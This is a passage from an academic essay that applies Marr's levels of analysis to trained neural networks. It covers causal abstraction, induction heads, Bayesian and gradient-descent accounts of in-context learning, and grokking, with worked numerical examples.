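This argument shows that a working description of the network must be long, but it doesn't rule out a simple procedure. A program that looks up words in a dictionary has a short algorithm and a lot of data. Seiller's definition of an algorithm uses a finite diagram for the order of the steps and a separate structure for the data. A trained network could likewise apply a few simple operations to a huge store of facts. Ruling this out would require evidence that the network mixes its steps with its facts, as the models of the past tense do.

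Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by changing the network's hidden values. Suppose a network is given two pairs of faces and should answer yes if both pairs match in expression or if neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, the correct answer is no. Researchers find the hidden values that seem to record the result for the first pair and replace them with values from a run in which that pair did not match. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to yes. They repeat this for many inputs and for each variable in the algorithm.

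This idea is called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) leans toward accepting a version of it as an account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The paper also notes that a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain little, and that people sometimes feel a network doesn't "really" implement an algorithm that fits it. That feeling may come partly from the translation between the network's hidden values and the algorithm's variables. If the translation is complicated enough, it might itself perform the computation attributed to the algorithm, which is the same problem that powerful probes have.

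So far, the evidence suggests that trained networks use tidy algorithms only for some tasks and some inputs. The waves in networks that learned modular addition are the clearest case, although researchers still disagree about the details. Griffiths and colleagues describe a circuit in a language model that completes sentences about two people. If John and Mary visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, the missing name should be Mary. One component detects that John appears twice, another suppresses his name, and a third copies the remaining one. This is a procedure in Marr's sense, but the circuit fails when the syntax changes slightly. Lillicrap and Kording's remark that nobody could say how such networks work is now out of date, but only for small parts of large models.

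Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the learning process, where a short algorithm certainly exists because people wrote it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the related suggestion of describing a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm and letting the rest emerge from these, but notes that the training data are also part of the description and are not compact. Such a description is useful for building a better network. Using it to predict how an existing network will respond to a picture of an unusual mango would require repeating the whole training process, and it would be easier to test the network on the picture.

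### Parts that nobody designed

Marr's levels work well for cash registers because engineers design the parts to fit the plan. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes this point about computers, which inspired Marr. Engineers build a computer to follow a high-level description exactly, so a programmer can mostly ignore the circuits. Evolution and development did not have to make brains fit such a description, and there may be no abstract description that captures a brain's behavior perfectly. Training does not have to make networks fit one either, since gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the loss, whether or not the result is easy to describe.

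An engineer might store two quantities, x = 3 and y = 1, in two separate parts, so that damage to the first part would affect only x. A network can instead store them in two neurons with the values x + y = 4 and x − y = 2, and recover x as half the sum of the neurons and y as half the difference. Setting the first neuron to zero then changes both results, giving x = 1 and y = −1. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reports that interpretability researchers find neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, even in very small networks.

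Parts like these can also affect which functions a system needs. McClelland and colleagues give the example of networks that store all their knowledge in shared connections. If such a network quickly learns new facts that conflict with old ones, it can lose much of what it had learned. Keeping memories more separate prevents this but makes the network worse at detecting what its experiences have in common. McClelland and two coauthors used this tradeoff to argue that the brain has two memory systems, one for fast learning and one for slow. Someone who started with an abstract definition of memory, as Marr recommended, would have had no reason to expect two systems.

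McClamrock has the best reply to this objection. He argues that Marr was wrong to fix the number of levels at three, and that the number in any system has to be discovered by studying it. There could be many, as in a computer where one program runs on top of another, or there could be none. At each level, people can ask what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what implements its basic steps. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* makes much the same point about brains, which consist of systems made of areas, areas made of networks, and networks made of neurons.

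One of Seiller's examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly takes remainders. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Another version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that implements the second version also implements the first, but a program that implements the first may find remainders another way. Subtraction is therefore an implementation detail of the first version but part of the algorithm in the second.

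McClamrock also thinks that Marr confused two ways of moving down a level. One is to divide a part into smaller parts, and the other is to describe the same part without mentioning its role. For example, identical valves in a carburetor can be a choke or a throttle, depending on whether they sit above or below the fuel jets. A researcher who switches from saying "this value records that the subject is plural" to saying "this neuron has the value 0.8" has made the second kind of move, because this leaves out the role without dividing the neuron. Confusing the two moves may be why people find it hard to decide whether features belong to the algorithm or the implementation.

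McClamrock's reply preserves Marr's levels for networks that nobody designed, but it is less helpful to the proposal. If levels depend on the system and on the size of its parts, calling circuits "implementational" is not very informative until someone specifies what they implement. McClamrock thought the dispute between Broadbent and the connectionists had gone wrong because each side claimed the single algorithmic level for itself, when there could be several such levels. He held that a theory at any of them must come close enough to what the parts beneath it do, and must not miss important patterns that a higher-level theory would capture. The description of modular addition in terms of waves does well on the first requirement, since the network worked slightly better when researchers removed everything the description left out. The circuit for John and Mary does worse, because a small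 change in the sentence is enough to break it.

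## In-context learning as a case with accounts at all three levels

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" will usually continue with "Polish", because the first two sentences show that the task is to give nationalities.

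Separate groups of researchers have explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference, as gradient descent inside the network, and as the work of circuits called induction heads. These look like a computational theory, an algorithm and an implementation, respectively. All three describe the trained network, whereas the three accounts of training differ in whether they describe the learning process or its result. In-context learning is the best case for seeing whether accounts at different levels can all be true together.

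### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one topic and format, which they call its concept. In a short biography, a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A network that predicts text does better if it infers the concept from what it has read so far. In their model, each training document comes from a concept drawn from a prior, and a network that has learned the training distribution perfectly gives the next word the probability

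p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The same ability lets the network use examples. Suppose the odds start at 10 to 1 against the nationality concept, and each example is four times as probable under that concept as under the only alternative. After two examples, the odds are 1.6 to 1 in favor of the nationality concept.

A list of examples is unlike a real biography, though, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If each jump favors the alternative by a factor of two, an example that would otherwise quadruple the odds only doubles them, and it takes four examples to reach 1.6 to 1. If the factor were above four, each additional example would lower the odds. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the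 concept than is lost to the mismatch.

The theory leaves the mechanism open. On a small artificial dataset, Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in both transformers and LSTMs, an older, recurrent architecture. Standard LSTMs have no attention, so they cannot use the attention-based mechanisms that other researchers later proposed for transformers. This is good evidence for multiple realization. But larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory of the training distribution alone cannot explain.

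According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this was the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, and several groups extended it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) keeps the idea of inference over hidden concepts and applies it to large language models, including models whose activations researchers have altered. Later researchers have mostly questioned which prior the network uses.

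### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. The transformer's own weights stay fixed, so the descent must take place in its hidden values.

A small example shows how this is possible. The prompt gives the outputs 2 and 4 for the inputs 1 and 2, and asks for the output for 3. The task is a line through zero with an unknown slope. If someone trained a model with a single weight on these examples, starting from zero and using half the squared error, the first step would give

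slope = η × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10η

so the prediction for 3 would be 30η. A linear attention layer can produce this number directly. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses the results to weight the earlier outputs. The total is η × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which is again 30η. The layer never stores a slope, but it gives the same answer as a model that has taken one training step. Further layers could take further steps.

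Whether this amounts to Bayesian inference depends on the number of steps. If slopes come from a standard normal distribution and the outputs contain random errors with variance 0.25, the posterior mean of the slope is

10 / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 1.90

Statisticians call this method ridge regression. One step gives the same slope if η is 0.19. But if the prompt instead pairs the input 1 with the output 2 twice, the posterior mean is 1.78, and one step with the same η gives only 0.76. Repeated steps with weight decay of 0.25 approach the posterior mean, reaching 1.76 after eight steps. Gradient descent is therefore an algorithm for this Bayesian computation if the network has enough layers. With one layer, the two accounts predict different answers for the second prompt.

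Finding weights that would make a transformer do this does not show that training produces them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) noted in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that researchers had constructed such weights for linear regression, but that more experiments were needed to test whether trained transformers match them.

### Induction heads

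An induction head is a piece of attention that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms", it predicts "Okafor" in three steps:

1. A copy head in an earlier layer, like the one in Lavie and colleagues' theory of attention, adds to each position a record of the word before it. The position of "Okafor" now also records "Ms".
2. At the second "Ms", the induction head searches for earlier positions that record "Ms" as the preceding word.
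3. It finds "Okafor" and raises the probability of that word.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads in 2022 as a mechanism for in-context learning. Induction heads, like other circuits, span two levels, although Ku and colleagues list them at the implementational level. The three steps are a procedure, which belongs to the algorithmic level, and only the choice of heads is implementation. Gradient descent and induction heads are therefore both partly algorithmic accounts and can compete.

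Later work still used induction heads to explain in-context learning on some tasks, but not on all. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments on a classification task in which networks first rely on an induction head and, after much more training, depend less on it and more on memorized answers. The paper's own experiments found the same shift from general learning to memorization in one-layer networks that never form induction heads, so changes in these heads cannot explain the shift in every case.

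### Specific algorithms under a Bayesian description

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that researchers can find specific algorithms for in-context learning, such as gradient descent and ridge regression, "without violating the Bayesian view".

The argument starts from the training loss. When training draws tasks from a distribution, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one that uses that distribution as its prior. Any other predictor's average loss is higher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the Bayesian ones. For example, if the Bayesian probability of the next symbol is 0.7 and the network gives it 0.9, the network's expected loss is higher by 0.15. Training therefore pushes the network toward Bayesian predictions, whatever steps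 the network uses to make them.

This shows that the accounts can be compatible, but not that they always are. Genewein and colleagues state that the network must be able to express the Bayesian predictor and that training must converge. They also cite a proof that one step of gradient descent is the best in-context learner that a single layer of linear attention can implement. Its answer may still be worse than the unrestricted Bayesian answer, as with the slopes of 0.76 and 1.78.

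The Bayesian view also makes predictions that hold for any mechanism. Genewein and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on flips of coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They looked for a short prefix that would prepare each network for a new source of flips. For a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, they found a prefix that made both networks optimal. They found none for a source equally likely to use a 20 percent coin or an 80 percent coin. In the Bayesian account, this is because any series of flips turns a uniform prior into a posterior with a single peak, while predicting this source optimally requires a posterior with two.

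However, the prefixes that worked for the single coin were six vectors that matched neither heads nor tails, and no series of six real flips worked as well. With similar prefixes, even an untrained transformer came close to optimal predictions for the two-coin source, while an untrained LSTM hardly improved. A theory that treats the input as evidence cannot predict this difference, because it depends on how each architecture processes vectors.

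### Memorizing and generalizing

The most detailed Bayesian account covers training as well as in-context learning. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem:

- In "balls and urns", the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one.
- In linear regression, it sees inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input.
- In classification, it sees labeled items, followed by a noisy version of one of them, and predicts the label.

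In each case they drew between 4 and 4,096 tasks, such as urns with random mixtures of balls, from a broad distribution and trained the network only on those tasks. They compared the network's predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole distribution.

Suppose training used two urns of red and blue balls, one 90 percent red and the other 10 percent red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to the mostly red urn, and so a probability of 0.89 to the next ball being red. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each color and gives 4/6, or 0.67. The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns, but it would do badly on an urn with equal numbers of each color.

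In classification, the generalizing predictor compares the new item with each item in the prompt and averages their labels, with weights that grow exponentially with similarity. If all the item vectors have the same norm, softmax attention can compute these weights exactly. With items of eight numbers and the noise that Wurgaft and colleagues used, a matching item typically gets about 600 times the weight of an unrelated one. Copying a label through attention is therefore one way to do Bayesian inference on this task.

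Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. In between, they generalized at first and memorized later. To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two predictors as hypotheses and training as evidence about them. The network's prediction is an average of the two, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The log odds in favor of memorizing are

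γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where N is the number of training steps, L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and K is its complexity. The subscripts M and G stand for memorizing and generalizing. The second term comes from a prior that gives a predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), so complex predictors start at a disadvantage. To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code for each predictor together with any stored data, such as the list of training urns.

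Suppose α is 0.5, the first term is 0.1 × √N, and the second term is 20. At 10,000 steps the log odds are −10 and the network almost entirely generalizes. At 40,000 steps the predictors have equal weight, and at 90,000 the network almost entirely memorizes. If more tasks raise the second term to 40, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps, so doubling the complexity term quadruples the number of steps needed. The crossover can come even later because more tasks can also bring the two predictors' losses closer together.

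The model fits very well. For each set of 11 training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters, α, β and γ, to 80 percent of the combinations of task number and training time, and kept the rest for testing. Over 72 such sets, the averages were an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns, and an agreement of 0.92 for classification. The model's probability for the memorizing predictor also correlated at 0.98 or higher with how close the network was to that predictor, although the model was not fitted to this measure. The model correctly predicted that the time until memorization grows faster than the number of tasks, though the last two observed times departed from the predicted curve.

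The model does not apply at the very start of training, when it would imply that an untrained network already generalizes. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the generalizing predictor by five to get a good fit. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway to memorization, although the model predicts that they should reach it. Lowering the learning rate during training helped in some runs, but in one regression setting it worked with 500 warmup steps and failed with 5,000.

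### An ideal solution with limits built in

Like McCoy and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues follow John Anderson's method of rational analysis. They present their analysis as an answer to why networks learn these strategies, but that answer depends largely on the computational limits they include. An ideal Bayesian learner with no preference for simplicity would favor the memorizing predictor as soon as the data supported it, because that predictor nearly always has the lower training loss.

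The numbers that describe the limits come from lower levels. α measures how inefficiently training uses its data, a fact about the dynamics. β fell as Wurgaft and colleagues widened the network's layers, so it depends on the architecture. The model also covers both systems in the two-column grid, since the memorizing and generalizing predictors describe the trained network and the odds between them describe the learning process. The theory's success does not support keeping the levels apart, because the theory mixes them.

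Fitting the limits also makes the "why" less convincing, much as choosing a prior to match the results would. Only three numbers were fitted for hundreds of checkpoints, which limits how far they could be adjusted to match the results, and the held-out tests are a good safeguard, but nobody derived β from the architecture before training.

### Too many tasks to memorize

Raventós and colleagues described in-context learning as non-Bayesian in the title of their paper. They trained transformers on regression problems, with up to 16 examples in each prompt and eight input numbers in each example, and varied the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks. With more training tasks, it began to solve new tasks much better than that predictor.

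There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the network more like the memorizing predictor. Above it, more training made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the network had memorized the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorizing predictor's prior with a blurred version and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better than this blurred predictor.

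This refutes only one prior. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a normal prior over all possible tasks, so above the threshold the network still behaves like a Bayesian predictor. But the refuted prior was the one the training objective justified. Genewein and colleagues' argument implies that a network that can express the memorizing predictor should keep moving toward it. To explain why a network stops at a higher loss, a theory has to include some property of training, such as a preference for simple solutions. Weight decay lowered the threshold in the experiments, which fits this explanation.

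Wurgaft and colleagues dispute part of the result. They found that, with further training, networks can approach both predictors at once but approach the memorizing one faster. If the distance to ridge regression falls from 4 to 3 while the distance to the memorizing predictor falls from 8 to 5, both papers' descriptions are true. The two groups disagree about much longer runs, in which Wurgaft and colleagues expect networks to end up memorizing in most cases. Their clearest examples have 256 and 512 tasks, far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured, although the networks and noise levels also differed. Longer runs with more tasks could settle the disagreement, because it is about a measurable quantity.

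### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise a stronger objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a property that many Bayesian models share whatever their prior. If the order of the data carries no information, such a model's forecast should not change, on average, when it generates more data for itself.

For example, a buyer starts with a uniform prior and tastes four mangoes, three of which are good. The chance that the next one is good is 4/6, or 0.67. Imagining another good mango first raises the chance to 5/7, and imagining a bad one lowers it to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by the chances of a good mango (0.67) and a bad one (0.33), is still 0.67. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Without it, a model's average prediction can change after it generates imagined examples, even though it has received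 no new evidence.

Falck and colleagues gave language models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of random data and let them continue the lists. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they continued for 25 flips, but many failed when they continued for 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also became more certain too slowly as they saw more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

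Their result applies to more than one prior. After 50 flips the starting prior hardly matters, and two quite different priors gave nearly identical ranges for the test. The result therefore counts against every ordinary Bayesian model in which order is irrelevant, but not against all Bayesian models. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, documents have an order, and a reader who expects that a list might end or change its pattern can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail the test. If the chance of a change is 1 percent at each step, the chance of at least one is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. Falck and colleagues raised this problem themselves and mostly relied on shorter continuations because of it. They also point out that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had extra training to follow instructions, which may have made them worse at this test.

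The defense makes the account harder to test, because someone can always call the probabilities that a language model gives to whole texts its prior. As with Bayesian models of the mind, the account needs a prior specified in advance, and Falck and colleagues showed that the most natural priors for coin flips and random numbers do not work for these models.

### An exact reference

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) compared language models with Bayesian inference under a completely explicit prior. They defined a tiny computer with five instructions and listed all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long. Shorter programs get more prior probability, as in Solomonoff induction. With the full list, they can calculate the exact posterior for the next output from any set of examples.

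They tested 105 configurations of language models, from small open models to frontier systems. The best answered 92 percent of the questions correctly. But among the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were farther from the exact posterior than a simple baseline that treats 0, 1 and "end" as equally likely at every step. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the posterior. If the posterior is 60 percent for one answer and 40 percent for another, a model that gives 99 percent to the first will score well on accuracy even though its probabilities are wrong.

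Ozelim and Zenil state that this does not prove the models irrational, because the models never learned which machine or prior the test used. The main comparison therefore rejects only one prior, which is a rather unusual one for a system trained on human text.

Ozelim and Zenil also test other priors. If a Bayesian predictor gives the true program a prior probability of p, its total loss on that program's output is at most log₂(1/p) bits. In 86.7 percent of nearly 24,000 sequences, models lost more than 10 bits, so a Bayesian model with the same losses must have given the true program a prior below 1 in 1,024. Such a low prior is quite plausible for a text model predicting the output of an unfamiliar machine. The sequences were also short, and Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that they cannot rule out an even smaller prior. As with the martingale test, a defender can keep the Bayesian account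 by changing the prior, but this test sets a numerical limit on how large it can be.

### Compatible pairs and rivals

The regression prompt from earlier, with outputs 2 and 4 for the inputs 1 and 2, is enough to separate several accounts:

| Account of what the network does | Predicted output for the input 3 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with a standard normal prior on slopes | 5.71 |
| Bayesian inference when training used only the slopes 0 and 1 | 3.00 |
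| Gradient descent with weight decay and many steps | 5.71 |
| One step of gradient descent with η = 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Copying earlier outputs with weights that add up to 1 | Between 2 and 4 |

Bayesian inference with the normal prior is compatible with gradient descent with many steps, which could be how the network carries out the inference. The network's output cannot distinguish the two accounts, but its hidden layers might, since gradient descent should approach 5.71 gradually from one layer to the next.

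Bayesian inference over the training tasks and gradient descent from zero are competing accounts of the network's output. Gradient descent from zero uses only the examples in the prompt, so its answer doesn't depend on which tasks the network saw in training. When Raventós and colleagues trained networks on few tasks, the networks' answers did depend on those tasks. Gradient descent from zero is therefore the wrong account of these networks, though it may be correct for networks trained on many tasks.

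Gradient descent and simple copying are also competing explanations for this prompt, because copying can only produce an average of 2 and 4, which can never reach 5.71. Networks that match ridge regression must therefore do more than copy. Copying is enough for the sentence about Ms Okafor, which has no slope to learn. One network could use both methods on different prompts.

The Bayesian and induction-head accounts are compatible in the classification task, where attention can compute the posterior average. They would conflict if a head always copied the single best match when the posterior was divided between two labels.

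The two Bayesian predictors conflict with each other, although both belong at the computational level. They also conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues' model of training, which predicts 4.36 where the network gives the two predictors equal weight.

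## What an account at one level rules out at another

A finding at the computational level can rule out a claim about the algorithm. For example, gradient descent starting from zero failed as an account of some networks because their answers depended on the tasks they were trained on. Marr's scheme doesn't explain how a finding at one level rules out a claim at another, and some neuroscientists consider that a shortcoming.

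Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, complain that careful results at one level do not limit the possibilities at any other, and refer readers to Poggio's afterword to *Vision*. In their example, a mechanical computer can win tic-tac-toe by brute force and a child can win it by using rules flexibly, so knowing the task doesn't tell us the algorithm or the machine.

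The task a system performs rules out some algorithms. Addition, for example, rules out any algorithm that drops the carry. In tic-tac-toe, a program that always takes the first free square will lose to a careful opponent, so a machine that never loses is not running that program.

Poggio also wants closer connections between levels. He thinks *Vision* was right for its time to present explanations at different levels as largely independent, because the problems a brain solves deserved study in their own right. By 2012 he wanted theories of the brain to make predictions at several levels, so that experiments at any of those levels could refute them.

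### Constraints in place of levels

Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, proposes a general definition of constraint between theories. One theory constrains the truth of another if a change in someone's belief in the first should change their belief in the second, assuming they understand all the implications. Suppose a researcher thinks the posterior account has an even chance of being true, and then learns an algorithmic-level fact about an optimizer that is four times as likely if the account is false. The researcher's probability for the account should fall to 20 percent, so the algorithmic finding constrains the computational claim.

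Philosophers more often discuss reduction, in which a lower-level theory is a more detailed version of a higher-level one. Danks treats reduction as a special case of constraint between theories. Accepting the detailed theory means accepting the general one, and accepting the general theory rules out every detailed theory that it cannot reduce to. Theories at the same level can also constrain each other. For example, if a theory of how a network learns addition and a theory of how it learns subtraction both rely on the same waves, evidence for one supports the other.

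Danks also argues that Marr's levels tie together three decisions that theorists can make separately: which parts of a theory correspond to real parts of the system, how closely the theory must match behavior, and whether the behavior is optimal. Two models of human learning could have identical equations, even if one describes how people should behave and the other only how they do behave. The second model fits neither the computational level, because it doesn't explain why people behave that way, nor the algorithmic level, because it doesn't specify the steps. The posterior account also falls outside Marr's levels if it only describes what training returns, but it can still conflict with an account of the optimizer.

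Whether behavior conflicts with a theory depends on how closely the theory has to match it. If a theory of mental arithmetic predicts that people will answer 93 to 76 + 17, and someone answers 83, the theory may be wrong, or it may never have been meant to cover lapses of attention. The equations alone don't determine which. When training returns the wrong function, supporters of the posterior account must likewise decide whether the account is wrong or was never meant to cover that case.

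### Algorithms that approximate an ideal

*Bridging Levels of Analysis for Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, Vul and Sanborn, 2012) describes another way to connect levels, which is to look for procedures that approximate an ideal solution. The strategy uses the Monte Carlo principle, which replaces an exact calculation with random samples. Suppose the posterior probability that a mango is good is 80 percent. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible always answers "good". A judge who reports a single sample from the posterior answers "good" 80 percent of the time, and one who reports the majority of five samples does so 94 percent of the time. Both sampling judges approximate the first, and experiments can tell all three apart by how often they answer "good".

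Familiar psychological models can turn out to be procedures of this kind. Exemplar models judge a new item by its similarity to remembered ones. Shi and colleagues (2010) interpret these models as importance sampling, a Monte Carlo method that draws samples and weights some more than others.

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) write that Marr and Poggio's levels "can, and should, be studied independently", but they also want to study levels between the computational and the algorithmic. One reason, given in an earlier version of the paper, is that studying those levels might show when a Bayesian model and a connectionist model are inconsistent.

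Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that theorists should start from the ideal. If they can revise their assumptions about the task whenever the ideal fails to match behavior, the ideal is arbitrary, and so is any approximation to it. Theorists who start this way also tend to blame every error on limited capacity, such as too few samples. But people make errors for other reasons, and in some tasks more capacity hurts their performance. The same criticism applies to training. In the two-weight model where one weight learns faster, averaging more runs would not bring the mean prediction from 2.5 to the posterior's 1, because the runs sample from the wrong distribution.

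Love prefers to start at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three, and use data from every level. For decades, psychologists disagreed about whether people learn a category by storing its members or by forming an average member, because both models fitted people's choices very well. Mack, Preston and Love then compared the changes inside each model with changes in brain activity, and the model that stores members matched better. In another experiment, people learned a rule with exceptions. A direct comparison showed no significant difference in brain activity between exceptions and ordinary items, but activity in one region rose and fell with a learning model's measures of recognition and error.

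These methods assume that a good algorithmic theory will leave a detectable trace in the brain. Love thinks this is hardly controversial, but the assumption is riskier for neural networks, since Braun and colleagues could arrange a network's hidden values in the shape of elephants without changing its predicted labels. Love also imagines a scanner that records every neuron at every moment, and argues that its data would not show how to treat depression. Researchers can already record every unit in an artificial neural network, and they still disagree about the "clock" and "pizza" accounts of how networks do modular addition.

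### Four constraints on accounts of training

For neural networks, at least four constraints connect the posterior, dynamics and representation accounts.

The outcome constraint requires training to return each function with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. If a function's posterior probability is 10 percent, about 100 of 1,000 independent runs should return it, with a standard deviation of about 9. A count of 200 would violate the constraint without a wider tolerance. A tolerance of a factor of ten, roughly the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found for common functions, would allow any count from 10 to 1,000.

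Training must also run long enough to reach the functions that the posterior favors. Suppose almost all the posterior probability is on one function, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of switching to it. After 1,000 steps, fewer than 10 percent of the runs have switched, so the reachability constraint fails. It holds after 50,000 steps, when more than 99 percent have switched. A defender could say that the posterior describes only very long runs, but then the account would make no prediction about networks trained for only 1,000 steps.

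The sufficiency constraint concerns what the network represents. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has to distinguish 113 answers. If everything passes through a layer of six units, each either on or off, the layer has only 64 possible states. The network can then get at most 57 percent of the sums right, however it was trained, so any claim that it adds perfectly is false.

Wibral and colleagues measure what neurons represent using mutual information, the number of bits that the activity of some neurons provides about a stimulus or another neuron. One of their examples is a neuron that responds when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Each input alone provides zero bits about the response, but together they provide one bit. Researchers who checked the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that the information was missing. They could also wrongly conclude that a network uses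 information because one of its layers contains it.

The order constraint requires the stages of training to match the order in which circuits form. An induction head relies on a copy head in an earlier layer. If a network learned to continue repeated patterns before it had a copy head, the induction head could not explain how it first did so. A matching order supports an explanation less strongly than a mismatch counts against it. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that, at a learning rate of 0.001, a measure of curvature began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalized. But the measure also grew 30 to 50 times larger in networks that never generalized, so its growth is not enough to cause generalization.

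### Grokking in the mango network

Grokking is a good test of these constraints because the network fits its training data early but does badly on test data for a long time before it generalizes. Alethea Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022 in networks trained on simple mathematical tasks. The transformer that learned to add with waves on a circle is a well-known example.

The mango network can do something similar. Suppose only softness affects taste, the one training example is the soft green mango, and the buyer accepts any fruit that scores above 0.5. The softness weights start at 0.5 and the color weights at 1. With very small steps and a weight decay of 0.01, the network fits the training mango to within 1 percent before t = 2. The training mango has a color of 0, so only weight decay changes the color weights. The color coefficient at time t is

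e^(−2 × 0.01 × t)

It falls below 0.5 at about t = 35, and until then the buyer wrongly accepts hard brown mangoes. If the weight decay is 0.001, the buyer accepts them until about t = 347, although the network fits the training mango before t = 2 in this case too.

No single posterior can match this network throughout training. The data and the parameter-function map are the same at t = 2 and t = 400, so a posterior that depends only on them is also the same. But every run that starts from these weights accepts hard brown mangoes at t = 2 and rejects them at t = 400. A posterior that meets the outcome constraint at one of these times therefore violates it at the other.

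Supporters of the posterior account therefore have to say at what point in training the comparison applies. Mingard and colleagues stopped training when the network first fit the training data perfectly, and a network that groks reaches that point before it generalizes. Theories based on Langevin training instead describe the network after the distribution of its weights has settled. The difference may not matter in many networks, but when a network groks, the two versions of the account conflict about what training returns.

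### A phase transition in the posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use the version with Langevin training. They explain grokking by how the settled distribution changes with the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network. People usually describe grokking as a change over training time, but they point out that test accuracy can also jump as the training set grows.

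In one of their models, a network with one hidden layer learns a target that depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. The target has a linear part and a smaller cubic part. Rubin and colleagues describe each hidden neuron by its overlap Φ with this direction. An overlap of 0 means the neuron has not learned the direction, and an overlap near 1 or −1 means that it has. The probability of an overlap is proportional to

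exp(−d × S(Φ))

where d is the number of inputs and S is a cost that depends on the data and the prior. If the costs of two overlaps differ by 0.02, the odds between them are about 7 to 1 with 100 inputs and nearly 500 million to 1 with 1,000. In a large network, a slight change in the costs can therefore abruptly change which overlap is most probable. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and boiling is an everyday example.

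The transition depends on

u = n² × σₐ² / (σ⁴ × d × N)

where n is the number of training examples, N is the number of hidden neurons, σ² is the variance of the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. For a cubic part of strength −0.3, the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. If u is 10 with 1,000 examples, the network needs about 1,740 examples to reach it. A network twice as wide needs about 2,460, if nothing else changes.

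Below the transition, every neuron's overlap with the target varies around 0. Just above the transition, only some neurons align, and with enough data they all do. Rubin and colleagues compare the mixed stage to droplets forming in a vapor. Each droplet lowers the pressure, so the vapor does not all condense at once. Similarly, the neurons that align reduce the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others. The same three stages occur in their second model, which learns modular addition.

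The theory describes precisely what forms inside the network but explains the delay less well. To simplify the mathematics, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance that defines grokking. In their experiments with finite datasets, the features change as predicted and the difference is present.

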